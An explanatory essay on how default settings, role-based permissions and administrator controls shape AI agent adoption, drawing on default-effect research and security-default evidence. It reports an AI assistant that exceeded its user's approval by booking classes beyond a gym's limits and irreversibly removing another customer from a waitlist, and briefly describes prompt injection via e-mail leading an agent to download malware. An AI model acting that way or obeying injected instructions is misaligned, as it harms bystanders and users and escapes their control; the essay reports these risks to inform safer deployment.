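# How Default Settings and Administrator Controls Shape the Spread of AI Agents

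## What are default settings and administrator controls, and how do they govern an AI agent?

A default setting is the vendor's choice, which applies unless someone changes it. At home, the person using the software can usually change it. At work, the employer buys a managed account for the whole organisation, which vendors call a workspace or a tenant. An administrator controls that account and can change the defaults and set what employees can use, often separately for each department or job.

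An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as files, browsers, email or code. Vendors now deliver agents through the same settings pages that IT departments have long used to manage calendars and file sharing. IT departments now also use these settings to decide whether an agent may read the company's email and act on it.

### Why an agent's permissions matter more than a chatbot's

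Researchers disagree about where a chatbot ends and an agent begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) uses four criteria to select the 30 products it covers, rather than adopting a single definition. Each product had to do most of a task on its own, though it could still rely on the user for critical decisions. It also had to pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without help. Finally, it had to handle vague requests across a range of related tasks and have write access to a computer, so that it could make changes.

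Permissions become a serious matter when they include write access. Suppose a sales employee has an agent that can read her incoming e-mail, open files on the shared drive and send messages in her name. If a chatbot drafted a reply that revealed a confidential discount, she would still have to copy the text and send it, whereas the agent could send the reply itself. Staufer and colleagues also distinguish chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on their output, from agents, which can cause harm directly.

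Her inbox adds another problem because anyone can write to it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, hoping the system will follow them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies abroad, gives the example of phishing e-mails that get an e-mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The law firm Mallesons warns of a "lethal trifecta" of sensitive data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The sales agent has all three as soon as someone lets it open files, read mail and send mail. If it weren't allowed to send mail, a malicious e-mail could still corrupt its summaries, but the attacker would lose the most direct way of getting data out.

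An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker being involved. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (Technology Decisions, August 2026) described an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not undo. A single incident does not show how often this happens, but the customer who lost the place had no say over the assistant's permissions.

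### Four decisions between release and action

Before the sales agent sends anything, the vendor, the IT department and the employee have each made a choice.

Vendors release each agent with a default setting. Some agents are on from the start. Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents* describes a default that lets employees use agents and lets the agents request access to any of the organisation's Workspace data. Other agents are off until someone with authority switches them on. A single product can mix the two. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks with connected apps and a browser, was on by default for members in July 2026. In August OpenAI added tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail message arrives, but left that permission off. Vendors' release schedules differ, but nearly all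 vendors leave the next decision to the customer.

The administrator can allow the agent, block it, or allow it only for some people. GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* describes four policy states for the company's cloud coding agent and presents them as a way to "pilot adoption progressively and manage risk". For the sales agent, an administrator might permit mail-triggered tasks only in the sales department. These decisions can cover less than they appear to. Blocking GitHub's own cloud agent does not block other companies' agents on the same platform, and administrators cannot use GitHub to manage agents in the Visual Studio Code editor.

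The employee then has to start using what the administrator allows. She must connect her Gmail account and describe a task, and she may never do so. She may also use a tool that her employer never approved, which security teams call shadow AI.

The last control is approval of the agent's individual actions, either through a prompt that asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it or through a rule. By default, OpenAI has ChatGPT ask the user to approve both the message and the recipients when it sends texts through Apple Messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets administrators set a rule for each tool in a connected app by marking it "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". In Anthropic's Cowork agent, employees must give approval in each task for tools that can write or change data, unless an administrator turns on a separate setting that removes this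 requirement. Prompts only work if someone is there to answer them, and Staufer and colleagues found that on several business platforms, a new e-mail or a database change can trigger an agent that then runs with no human involvement. Prompts can also be incessant, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents tend to offer automated AI guardrails as the only alternative.

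A refusal by the vendor or administrator applies to a whole workspace, while a refusal at an approval prompt stops only one message. The people who decide also know different things. Staufer and colleagues point out that a platform company cannot anticipate every situation in which customers will use its agents, and that customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The administrator knows which files are sensitive but must largely trust that the agent is reliable.

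### On, off, unconfigured and inherited

An administrator can explicitly turn a setting on or off. A setting is unconfigured when no administrator has made that choice, and inherited when it takes its value from a higher level of the organisation. Google's *Change service settings for different users* shows how inheritance works. An administrator places the sales staff in an organisational unit, which at first inherits its parent unit's settings. The administrator can override an inherited setting for that unit alone and restore the inheritance later. Changes to the parent's setting also apply to the unit unless it has an override.

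When a setting is unconfigured, the vendor has to supply a rule that determines whether it is on or off. The problem is older than AI. In Microsoft's *Why do Group Policy settings require me to have a degree in philosophy?* (2011), the engineer Raymond Chen explained the three states of Group Policy, the system companies use to control Windows computers. "Enabled" changes the normal behaviour and "Disabled" keeps it. "Not configured" means "Let somebody else decide", and Windows keeps looking for another policy that decides the setting.

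Within a year, GitHub applied opposite defaults to settings that administrators had left unconfigured in Copilot, its AI coding assistant, with features off under a 2025 rule and AI models on under a 2026 rule. GitHub's larger customers have an enterprise account that contains several organisations, and both levels can set Copilot policies. In November 2025, GitHub (2025) corrected a fault so that when an enterprise policy was unconfigured, the matching organisation policy would default to disabled. In July 2026, GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) gave customers 28 days' notice that unconfigured models would begin to follow a new default policy, which would be on unless an administrator turned it off. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) announced the start of enforcement in late August.

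GitHub did not change administrators' explicit choices, and it exempted open-weight models and models outside its data retention agreement. In July, employees could not use a model that an administrator had refused or one that no administrator had reviewed. By September, the refused model was still unavailable, but the unreviewed one was available unless it was exempt. GitHub has since said that it may require customers to make an explicit decision about the default policy itself.

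### How settings at several levels combine

An employee in a large company may belong to a department, two project groups and a pilot scheme, each with its own settings for the same agent. When these settings conflict, the software needs a rule for which one applies, and vendors have chosen different rules.

In OpenAI's system, a role is a set of permissions, and a member can hold several roles, either directly or through groups. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that since August 2026, each role can set an eligible permission to Default, On or Off. Default applies the workspace's setting. A member has a permission if any of their ordinary roles grants it. OpenAI's *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025) had already told universities that "allow" rules took precedence over "deny" rules.

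The rule fits in a line of arithmetic. Write *w* for the workspace setting, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and give each of a member's roles a value *v*: 1 for On, 0 for Off and *w* for Default. Under OpenAI's rule the member has access if max(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = 1. If the strictest setting won, the test would be min(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = 1. The two tests part as soon as the roles disagree:

| Workspace | Role A | Role B | One grant is enough | Strictest setting wins |
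|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Default | Default | Allowed | Allowed |
| On | Off | On | Allowed | Blocked |
| On | Off | Default | Allowed | Blocked |
| Off | Default | On | Allowed | Blocked |
| On | Off | Off | Blocked | Blocked |

The row with Off and Default is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a security team creates a role that turns a permission off and assigns it to the finance department. The finance staff also hold a general staff role, which is still set to Default and so follows the workspace setting. That setting is on, so the new role changes nothing. To block one person, the administrator has to find every role that person holds. Three roles, each explicitly on or off, can be combined in eight ways, of which seven give access under the additive rule and one gives access under the strict rule. An oversight therefore tends to leave a permission on under the additive rule and off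 under the strict rule.

Anthropic, which also combines the permissions from all of a member's roles, says this lets a base role cover common features while further roles add specific ones. If the most restrictive role prevailed instead, an employee who joined a tightly restricted project could lose tools she needs for the rest of her job. OpenAI makes an exception for members who need more protection. A Lockdown Mode role can restrict web search, agent mode and other network features even when an ordinary role grants them.

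Microsoft Intune, a service for managing company devices, follows the strict rule. When two compliance policies cover the same setting, Intune applies the more restrictive one. Anthropic combines both rules. Between levels (contract, organisation, role and individual user), the most restrictive setting applies, so a role cannot restore a feature that the organisation has turned off. If the organisation marks the sales agent's send-mail tool "Needs approval" and the employee's role sets it to "Always allow", she still has to approve each message. When a user has several roles, a grant from any one of them is enough at the role level.

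When an employee holds licences from several organisations in one enterprise, GitHub's choice of which policy applies depends on the feature. It applies the most restrictive policy to a few features that it considers most sensitive, such as access to usage metrics through its API. It applies the least restrictive policy to its cloud agent and the agent mode in code editors, so the employee can use them everywhere if one organisation allows them. At Google, a specific setting overrides a general one, so an administrator can turn agents off and still allow a single agent by name, unless the whole Gemini Enterprise service is off.

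An administrator can therefore truthfully report having blocked an agent that some employees can still use. Estimating access by counting the switches turned off would understate how many people have it.

### Two hypotheses about off-by-default release

Vendors that ship an agent switched off present this as caution. ASD (2026) advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally, limit them to low-risk tasks and enforce strict privilege controls. Leaving the agent off by default gives administrators time to put these measures in place. On this view, the default slows risky adoption because some administrators never enable the agent, and others enable it later, for fewer people or with tighter approval rules.

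The rival hypothesis is that releasing an agent switched off by default mainly moves responsibility to the customer. On this view, administrators switch the agent on soon after release because colleagues want it, and they change little else. Where administrators refuse, employees move the blocked work to another tool or account (substitution). Agent use ends up about the same as if the agent had been on by default, but the vendor can now point to the customer's choice.

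Lower exposure, meaning the total agent use over time that could cause harm, would be evidence of slower adoption. The best test would compare similar workspaces, some with the agent on at release and some with it off, and would include use on personal accounts. A fall in approved use alone would not be enough, because approved use also falls when people switch to personal accounts. A delay would count even if every workspace eventually enabled the agent, especially if the vendor fixed faults in the meantime.

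Supporting the responsibility hypothesis requires evidence both that exposure hardly changes and that duties pass to the customer. There are signs that duties do pass to the customer. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally leave it to customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and that platforms for building agents tend to offer guardrails as optional modules. But they looked across platforms without comparing defaults, so their findings cannot show that an off switch shifted any responsibility. A better test would be to look for duties that a customer acquires by turning a setting on or off. In one small example, organisations that turn off automatic updates for OpenAI's desktop app become responsible for installing security fixes promptly.

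A vendor's or employer's statement about responsibility may also be legally invalid. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) includes a template notice for employees when a scan finds an AI agent on their computers. An earlier version told them they remained responsible for whatever the agent did. The researchers deleted that sentence because it might misstate the law in some countries. In France, they note, an employee's liability to the employer is limited, and the employer is liable to outsiders for what its employees do.

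Both hypotheses can be partly true. Suppose 100 workspaces would each use an agent for a full year if it were on by default. Instead, it is off by default, and 40 workspaces never enable it while 60 enable it after three months. Approved use falls from 100 workspace-years to 45, all of it explicitly authorised by a customer's administrator. If half of the missing use moves to employees' personal accounts, total exposure is 72.5 workspace-years. That is about a quarter less than with the agent on by default, but 27.5 of those workspace-years have no administrator.

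## How often do people change a default setting?

The outcome for those 100 workspaces depended on the invented assumption that 40 would never enable the agent. Researchers have measured how often individuals keep the default when deciding for themselves about a pension, organ donation or a piece of software. In some studies a quarter of people keep it and in others nearly everyone does, so a forecaster could find a published figure to support almost any forecast. Administrators may well behave differently from the people in these studies, because they decide for others as part of their job.

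Some of the confusion comes from treating retention and the default effect as the same thing. Retention is the share of people who leave a default in place. The default effect is the share who end up with an option when it is the default, minus the share who end up with it when they have to choose it. Suppose an agent is off by default and 95% of employees leave it off. If 95% would also have turned it off had it been on by default, retention is 95% but the default effect is zero.

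### Pension savers and organ donors

Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees automatically in its 401(k), a retirement savings plan run through the employer. New employees could opt out, while those hired earlier had needed to sign up. Fifteen months after the change, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new hires, according to a book chapter by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, including Madrian. Across the whole company it was only 11 points higher, because the new rule did not apply to existing staff.

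This is good evidence because the employees had real money at stake and both groups worked for the same employer. But it comes from one company, and fifteen months is a short time compared with how long people save for a pension. People who have to sign up often do so eventually. In NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 25% of workers hired before automatic enrolment had joined after one month and about 80% after 20 months.

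The best-known figures on defaults concern organ donation. In 2003 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people must register to become donors (opt-in) with countries that presume consent unless someone objects (opt-out). The Netherlands had the highest consent rate of the opt-in countries, but it was only 27.5%, even though the Dutch authorities had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register. Sweden had the lowest rate of the opt-out countries, at 85.9%, and most of the others were above 99%.

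Those percentages describe legal consent, but many readers have taken them for donation rates. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives*, complains that even Daniel Kahneman misinterpreted the study, and quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely saying the chart showed different "levels of organ donations". Johnson and Goldstein estimated the effect on donations separately. After allowing for differences in transplant infrastructure, education and religion, they found that presumed consent raised the rate from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. This was an increase of 16%, while registered consent rose several times over.

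Consent does not always lead to a transplant, because families object, doctors hesitate to rely on a default, or hospitals lack the staff or equipment to recover an organ. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), concluded that presumed consent is one factor among many and urged governments to invest in health care infrastructure as well. An explicit choice may also carry more weight than silence. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England figures for 2010 to 2012, when the organ recovery rate among medically suitable patients was 32 to 44 percentage points higher for those who had registered as donors. Registered donors may have had more willing families to begin with, so registration may not explain the whole gap.

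For an AI agent, the counterpart of presumed consent is access that nobody asked for and that many employees may never use.

### Word files, routers and Windows updates

Evidence about software is closer to the subject but weaker. In the early days of personal computing, the usability researcher Jared Spool asked people to find the file where Microsoft Word stored their settings and e-mail it to him, and several hundred did. He reports in *Do users change their settings* that fewer than 5% had changed any of the more than 150 settings. Programmers and designers, however, almost always changed something, and often changed more than 40% of the options.

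Spool's figure is widely repeated, although his study was informal. He gives no exact count or date, and his volunteers had to be willing and able to find a configuration file. That probably biases the result towards people who tinker, which makes the 5% more striking. The 5% also means that programmers and designers can have been only a small part of the sample, so his figures for them are based on few people.

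*Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 392 people and estimated that 91% of their routers ran with default settings. The researchers started with their own contacts, who passed the questionnaire on to friends and groups, so the respondents do not represent any country's population. More than 40% had a background in information technology. The researchers relied on respondents' answers and did not inspect the routers. Many respondents had changed the default password, which router setup screens often ask users to do. People seem much more willing to change a setting when asked.

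Self-reports are also unreliable because people are often wrong about their own settings. In *Out of the Loop*, Wash, Rader and colleagues (2014) interviewed 37 graduate students who used Windows 7 and compared their accounts with logs from their laptops. Twenty-eight misunderstood what their computer was doing about software updates, and over half could not carry out their intentions. Many of the machines were more secure than their owners meant them to be, because Windows installed updates automatically. The sample was small and excluded anyone with formal training in managing computers, but the logs make this study the most trustworthy of the three software studies on what people's settings actually were.

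Retention figures are often misread as a measure of consent. An employee may leave an agent on without having agreed to it, or leave it off while believing that it is on.

Wash and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison of Windows XP computers. Only 5% of those on an older release were fully up to date, compared with 90% of those on a release that installed updates automatically by default. The default surely helped, but people who had moved to the newer release were by definition people who installed updates.

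### Effort, recommendation and reference point

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep default settings: changing the setting takes effort, people read the default as a recommendation, and they judge the alternatives against it. Each reason leads to a different prediction about an agent that is switched off by default. In the earlier example, the sales employee's employer might let her switch on the agent herself.

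Effort is the simplest explanation for why people keep default settings. If a sales agent is off by default, an employee who wants to use it has to learn that it exists, find the setting and connect her mailbox. In *Skip, Skip, Skip, Accept!!!*, Ramokapane, Mazeli and Rashid (2019) watched 27 phone users try to change settings that the manufacturer had chosen. They had picked people who rated themselves as reasonably capable, yet many still struggled to find the controls. Participants blamed hidden menus and their own lack of knowledge. If effort is what stops the employee from turning on the sales agent, a one-click invitation on her home screen would remove most of the default's effect, and requiring her to send a request form to the IT department would strengthen it.

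A user may also take an "off" default as advice. Spool's Word users had automatic saving switched off, at the risk of losing their work, and several told him that "Microsoft must know what they are doing". Spool's contacts at Microsoft told him that a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as a placeholder and never received the real defaults. If this explanation is right, an "off" default deters people most when they trust whoever set it. It should deter them less if the vendor advertises the same agent at the top of the screen, since the advertisement contradicts the advice.

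The reference point matters because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. With the agent off, the sales employee's starting point is her work as it is now, so an e-mail sent to the wrong customer would be a loss and the hour saved would be a gain. If the agent had been on for a month, giving up that hour would be a loss. So switching an agent off after release should meet more resistance than never having switched it on, even if the setting ends up the same.

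Effort alone cannot explain why people keep default settings. Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state and could change their donor status with a single click. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. The choice was hypothetical.

In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues tried to separate the three reasons using published studies. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would have triggered each reason. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more of an implied recommendation or a clearer reference point. Effort made no detectable difference, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from that because few of the experiments varied how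 hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary this. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

### How large is the average effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68). About two thirds of the studies looked at yes-or-no choices, and in those the default raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

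The two figures are not interchangeable. For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues used an arcsine transformation. In its usual form, with *p*₀ as the share who choose an option when they have to ask for it and *p*₁ as the share who have it when it is the default,

*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₀.

The same *d* therefore corresponds to a different percentage-point increase depending on where uptake starts. An effect of 0.68 raises uptake from 2% to about 21%, from 10% to about 38%, or from 50% to about 81%.

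The bigger difficulty is that results vary so much between studies. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed a clear negative effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues attribute about 98% of the variation to real differences between studies and 2% to chance. Their 95% confidence interval, from 0.53 to 0.83, describes the average across studies. Working back from that interval gives a spread between studies of nearly 0.6, so the likely range for a new study is much wider, from about −0.5 to 1.8. If 10% of people would ask for an option, making it the default could plausibly result in uptake anywhere from 1% to 89%.

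Experiments that find no clear effect tend to stay unpublished, which could make the average too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found, if anything, the reverse. Their correction added eight apparently missing studies and raised the average to 0.80. But they cautioned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

Researchers disagreed in 2022 about how well nudges work. Nudges, which include defaults, reminders and simpler letters, steer people's choices without forbidding any option or changing the financial incentives much. Mertens and colleagues had pooled 447 effects and reported an average of *d* = 0.43, according to the statistics blog Data Colada. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined several statistical models of how studies go unpublished,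 giving more weight to the models that best predicted the data, and the average fell to 0.04.

That title overstates the case against defaults. Maier and colleagues also split the nudges by type. For nudges that give people information, they found evidence that the average effect was zero. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. When the researchers kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if structural nudges worked on average as if they did not.

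Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, were just as sceptical of the headline figure. Their three corrections gave averages between −0.01 and 0.08. Yet they named defaults as one of the few exceptions, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues. This endorsement adds little new evidence because it relies on the same published studies. A 2023 review, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, found a similar average for defaults, 0.58, but from only 14 effects and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Replication Index was still reviewing the competing corrections in September 2026, in *What is the Effect of Nudging* (2026).

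*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) avoids the problem of missing studies by using the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government. In 126 trials covering more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. The typical journal trial had 484 people in each group, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials, so chance could more easily produce a large effect. In the version published in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

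These results don't justify dividing the default effect by six, because DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their main analysis. Of all the trials the two units had run, only one that would otherwise have qualified tested a change of default. Government agencies could rarely change defaults, and DellaVigna and Linos say that defaults tend to have larger effects than the nudges they studied. Their results are a good reason to distrust small published experiments on defaults, but a much weaker reason to distrust Madrian and Shea, who compared how employees at a real company used their pay.

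### What is left after several years

Pension researchers have since questioned whether a large early effect lasts. *Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), written partly by some of the economists who had done most to establish the original result, studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. The new rules covered only people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

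They first estimated the effect as earlier papers would suggest, taking the difference in savings in the first year of employment, assuming that 85% of people would accept the automatic increases, and ignoring withdrawals. That gave extra savings worth 2.6% of income. When they followed what employees actually did, the figure fell to 0.6%.

Several things had reduced the effect. Employees who had to sign up raised their own contributions over time and closed much of the gap. Many people refused the automatic increases. On average across 21 companies, 43% accepted the first, 36% the second and 29% the third. People also changed jobs, often before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts when they left.

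Nine companies is a small sample, and the share of employees who refuse the increases varies. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 60% of employees accepted the increases. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their sample may have been more likely to notice the date of each increase. That would fit the behavior of the router owners who changed the one setting they were asked about. Using Vanguard's higher acceptance rates brought the estimated long-run effect of the policies closer to 1% of income, still far below the early estimates.

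The 77% drop should not be applied to AI agents, because employees can't cash out an agent when they leave a job. But the tendency of workers without automatic enrolment to catch up later plausibly does apply. Choi and colleagues cite an analysis of 46 pension plans by the economist Taha Choukhmane, who estimated that among workers who stay with their employer, automatic enrolment stops adding to total contributions after the first year. If employees are similarly late to start using an agent, turning it off by default would only delay its use, and a survey in the first month would make that delay look like a lasting refusal.

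### When people override the default

People are much less likely to keep a default when they notice and dislike what it does. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a pension plan that took 12% of pay unless employees chose otherwise, a much higher default than economists had studied before. A year after joining, only 25% of employees had kept that rate.

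Defaults have less effect when people have time to think. In four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, White and colleagues (2021, *The Limits of Defaults*) found that making the desired action the default led more people to take it when they had to decide quickly. When they had longer, the advantage was trivial or absent. According to the review article *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a nudge's success also depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours.

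People may keep a default because they prefer it, because they have grown used to it, or because they have never thought about it, and a retention figure doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed an experiment to tell them apart. They recruited 2,354 people who searched the web on desktop computers, 96% of whom mainly used Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension.

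One group had to choose a search engine and got detailed help setting it up, which removed the effort of switching and the chance of overlooking the choice. Only 1.2% of the Google users picked Microsoft's Bing. This suggests that nearly all of them stayed with Google because they preferred it, or thought they did.

A second group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. They then had to make the same choice as the first group, with no payment attached, and 33% of the Google users who had switched kept Bing. In an exit survey, 66% of those who kept it said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it, so both learning and habit seem to have played a part.

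Allcott and colleagues paid a third group $10 to switch to Bing for two days and didn't remind them to switch back afterward. Of those who accepted, 60% were still using Bing after two weeks and 46% after two months. When asked why, 38% of those who had stayed said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back.

The difference between the 60% who stayed on Bing when left alone and the 33% who stayed when asked is a rough measure of inattention. The two groups are not quite alike, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all the results and estimated that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, while the effort of switching hardly matters. The participants were better educated and better off than American adults overall, and switching may be harder on a phone.

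The search engine experiment suggests a drawback of off-by-default release that the pension studies could not show. People who have never used a product may underrate it, and if it stays off, they never get the experience that might change their minds. Asking employees on the first day whether they want an AI agent could therefore yield far fewer users than asking them after a two-week trial. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether their first impression of the risks was right. The comparison with agents is imperfect, because Bing and Google do much the same job and a poor search result rarely does lasting harm.

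### A range for the default effect

When employees can turn on an agent themselves, it is reasonable to assume that releasing it switched off lowers early uptake by 5 to 50 percentage points. The bottom of the range comes from Maier and colleagues' corrected estimates for structural nudges, which amount to roughly 6 to 11 points when about half of people would choose the option. The top comes from Madrian and Shea's study of new hires. The published average of 27 points is near the middle, and is probably somewhat too high if failed experiments went unpublished.

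The effect also has an upper limit. If only 10% of employees would use an agent that was switched on for them, leaving it off cannot lower uptake by more than 10 percentage points.

Where an agent falls in the range depends mostly on whether people already have an opinion about it. The low end fits an agent that employees have heard of and want, or one that the software repeatedly prompts them to try. The high end fits an agent that many employees would happily use if it were already on but few would look for. In both cases, the gap should narrow over the first year or two as employees who want the agent turn it on.

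The share of people who keep a default needs a separate assumption. For settings buried in a menu, 90% or more is plausible, though the evidence comes from Spool's volunteers and the router survey. For defaults whose effects people notice, the pension and search studies suggest a share between 25% and about 60%.

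## Do professional administrators change defaults, and do safer defaults prevent harm?

Unlike the pension savers and Bing users, administrators know where the controls are and answer to others for what goes wrong, so it is reasonable to expect fewer forgotten settings at work than at home. Among Spool's volunteers, programmers and designers changed far more of Word's options than the others did, which supports this expectation.

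Other features of the job slow administrators down. A workspace can have hundreds of settings, most of which never cause trouble. An administrator who changes one and locks out the sales team will get complaints within minutes, while leaving a weak setting in place for another year will probably draw none unless someone breaks in. If people blame administrators more for disruption than for delay, administrators have a reason to wait.

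Many workspaces have no professional administrator. Alex Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022) that companies often lack security experts and sometimes have no IT team. The administrator may be whoever set up the company's e-mail.

Security settings offer the best evidence on how administrators behave, because vendors have changed the default settings for millions of customers and measured some of the results.

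### Multi-factor login at Microsoft

Multi-factor login requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app. It protects an account whose password someone has guessed or stolen, and Microsoft cites formal studies in which it reduced account takeovers by over 99%. In 2013 the company began requiring a second factor on its consumer accounts, such as those for Outlook.com and Xbox, which it could do because it set the rules for them. Customers' administrators set the rules for business accounts, and Microsoft found that these administrators feared annoying their users and were short of money, staff and time.

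In 2017, when multi-factor login was optional, only 0.7% of monthly active business users used it, on a lenient count that included other companies' login systems. Microsoft made it free for every business customer in 2018, but the share rose only to 1.8% over the next year, so price was evidently not the main obstacle. Microsoft estimated that full adoption would take another 50 years at that rate, but at 1.1 percentage points a year it would take nearly 90.

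Other vendors' customers also had accounts without a second login factor. In 2022, *State of AWS Security*, a study by the cloud-monitoring company Datadog, found that 40% of organisations had at least one user who could log in to Amazon's cloud console without one. In 2024, attackers used stolen passwords to take data from customers of the cloud company Snowflake whose accounts had no second factor.

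In October 2019 Microsoft introduced "security defaults" for new workspaces. These settings require everyone to register for multi-factor login, ask for the second factor when a login looks unusual, and block older e-mail programs and other software that cannot handle multi-factor login. Weinert (2020) reported in *Introducing security defaults* that Microsoft had switched them on in more than 60,000 new workspaces. Over 5,000 older workspaces had opted in, and only a few hundred workspaces, roughly 1%, had opted out.

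That early figure was too low to predict later opt-outs. In November 2023, Microsoft reported only that more than 80% of new workspaces left security defaults on, so up to a fifth may have turned them off. By then, administrators had had up to four years to run into problems. But some of those who opted out were probably tightening their security. Microsoft sells a more flexible tool, Conditional Access, which cannot run alongside security defaults, and Weinert reported that most of the early opt-outs were to use it. The opt-out rate therefore overstates how many administrators rejected multi-factor login.

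In 2022, Microsoft began extending security defaults to workspaces created before October 2019 whose administrators had never changed a security setting. It started with customers who seemed least likely to have trouble, leaving out those who still used the older login software. Administrators received an e-mail and then a prompt when they signed in. They could accept, refuse, or put off the decision for up to 14 days. More than 94% of these workspaces kept the new settings.

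The 94% figure does not generalize to all administrators, because Microsoft had picked people who leave settings alone, and they left these alone too. The figure is still informative, because the same inaction had kept these workspaces unprotected for years. Their administrators needed someone to turn on multi-factor login for them, but they did not need persuading that it was worthwhile, or at least too few of them objected to matter.

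Use across all business customers rose more slowly than one might expect from the retention figures. Weinert put it at about 9% in January 2020, by what he called the "most optimistic" measure, and VentureBeat later reported 22%, citing Microsoft's first *Cyber Signals* report. By November 2023 it was just over 37%. These figures are not a consistent series, and Microsoft attributes part of the growth to changes in working life during the pandemic.

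More than half of the 2023 total came from security defaults, so they accounted for at least 18% of business users. That share is much smaller than the 80% or 94% retention rates among workspaces, partly because many workspaces had not received the default, and partly because those rates count a firm with three employees the same as a firm with 30,000. Microsoft says the older workspaces it switched over were often smaller and simpler. Forecasts of agent use should therefore weight workspaces by their number of employees.

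### Did the login default reduce break-ins?

Microsoft reports that workspaces with security defaults suffer 80% fewer compromises than those without. Weinert gave the same percentage in 2022, but he compared workspaces that had security defaults with all workspaces.

Neither comparison is a controlled trial, and the results could be biased in either direction. Small firms may attract fewer determined attackers, which would make the default look more effective than it is. But Weinert says that organisations without IT staff are often the most vulnerable. The comparison group also includes companies that already protect themselves with Conditional Access, which would make the default look less effective. Microsoft switched older workspaces over in stages, so comparing those it switched early with those still waiting would have been more convincing.

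Microsoft's consumer accounts provide a partial check. Hacking fell by more than 80% after the company required a second factor on those accounts. This before-and-after comparison has different weaknesses but gives a similar result. All of these numbers come from Microsoft's internal data, but the size of the effect is believable because a second factor directly blocks the most common attack.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) describes break-ins at Microsoft 365 customers by methods that defeat some or all forms of multi-factor login. Trying stolen passwords was still the most common way in. More than half of business users were unprotected, so most attackers had little need to change their methods. The default may look less effective once they do.

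Microsoft designed its next default for larger customers and addressed the fear of disruption more directly. In November 2023 it announced ready-made Conditional Access policies that would switch on after 90 days unless an administrator opted out. During those 90 days, the policies ran in "report-only" mode, which logged what they would have done without blocking anyone, so an administrator could see which employees they would have challenged and make exceptions. By February 2024, Microsoft had placed such policies in more than 500,000 workspaces, according to *Auto rollout of Conditional Access policies in Microsoft Entra ID* (Gupta, 2024).

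### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. Finance departments use macros to automate spreadsheets, and criminals have used them to spread malware since the 1990s, as the security company Sophos points out. Office used to show a warning with a button marked "Enable content", and an attacker only had to persuade someone to click it.

Administrators could already block macros in files from the internet when Microsoft announced in February 2022 that it would block them by default. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that users now see a sterner warning with no button to enable the macro. Someone who trusts the file has to open its properties and unblock it there. The change therefore works largely by making macros harder to enable. It applies only where the relevant policy is unconfigured, so organisations that had already set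 the policy kept their setting.

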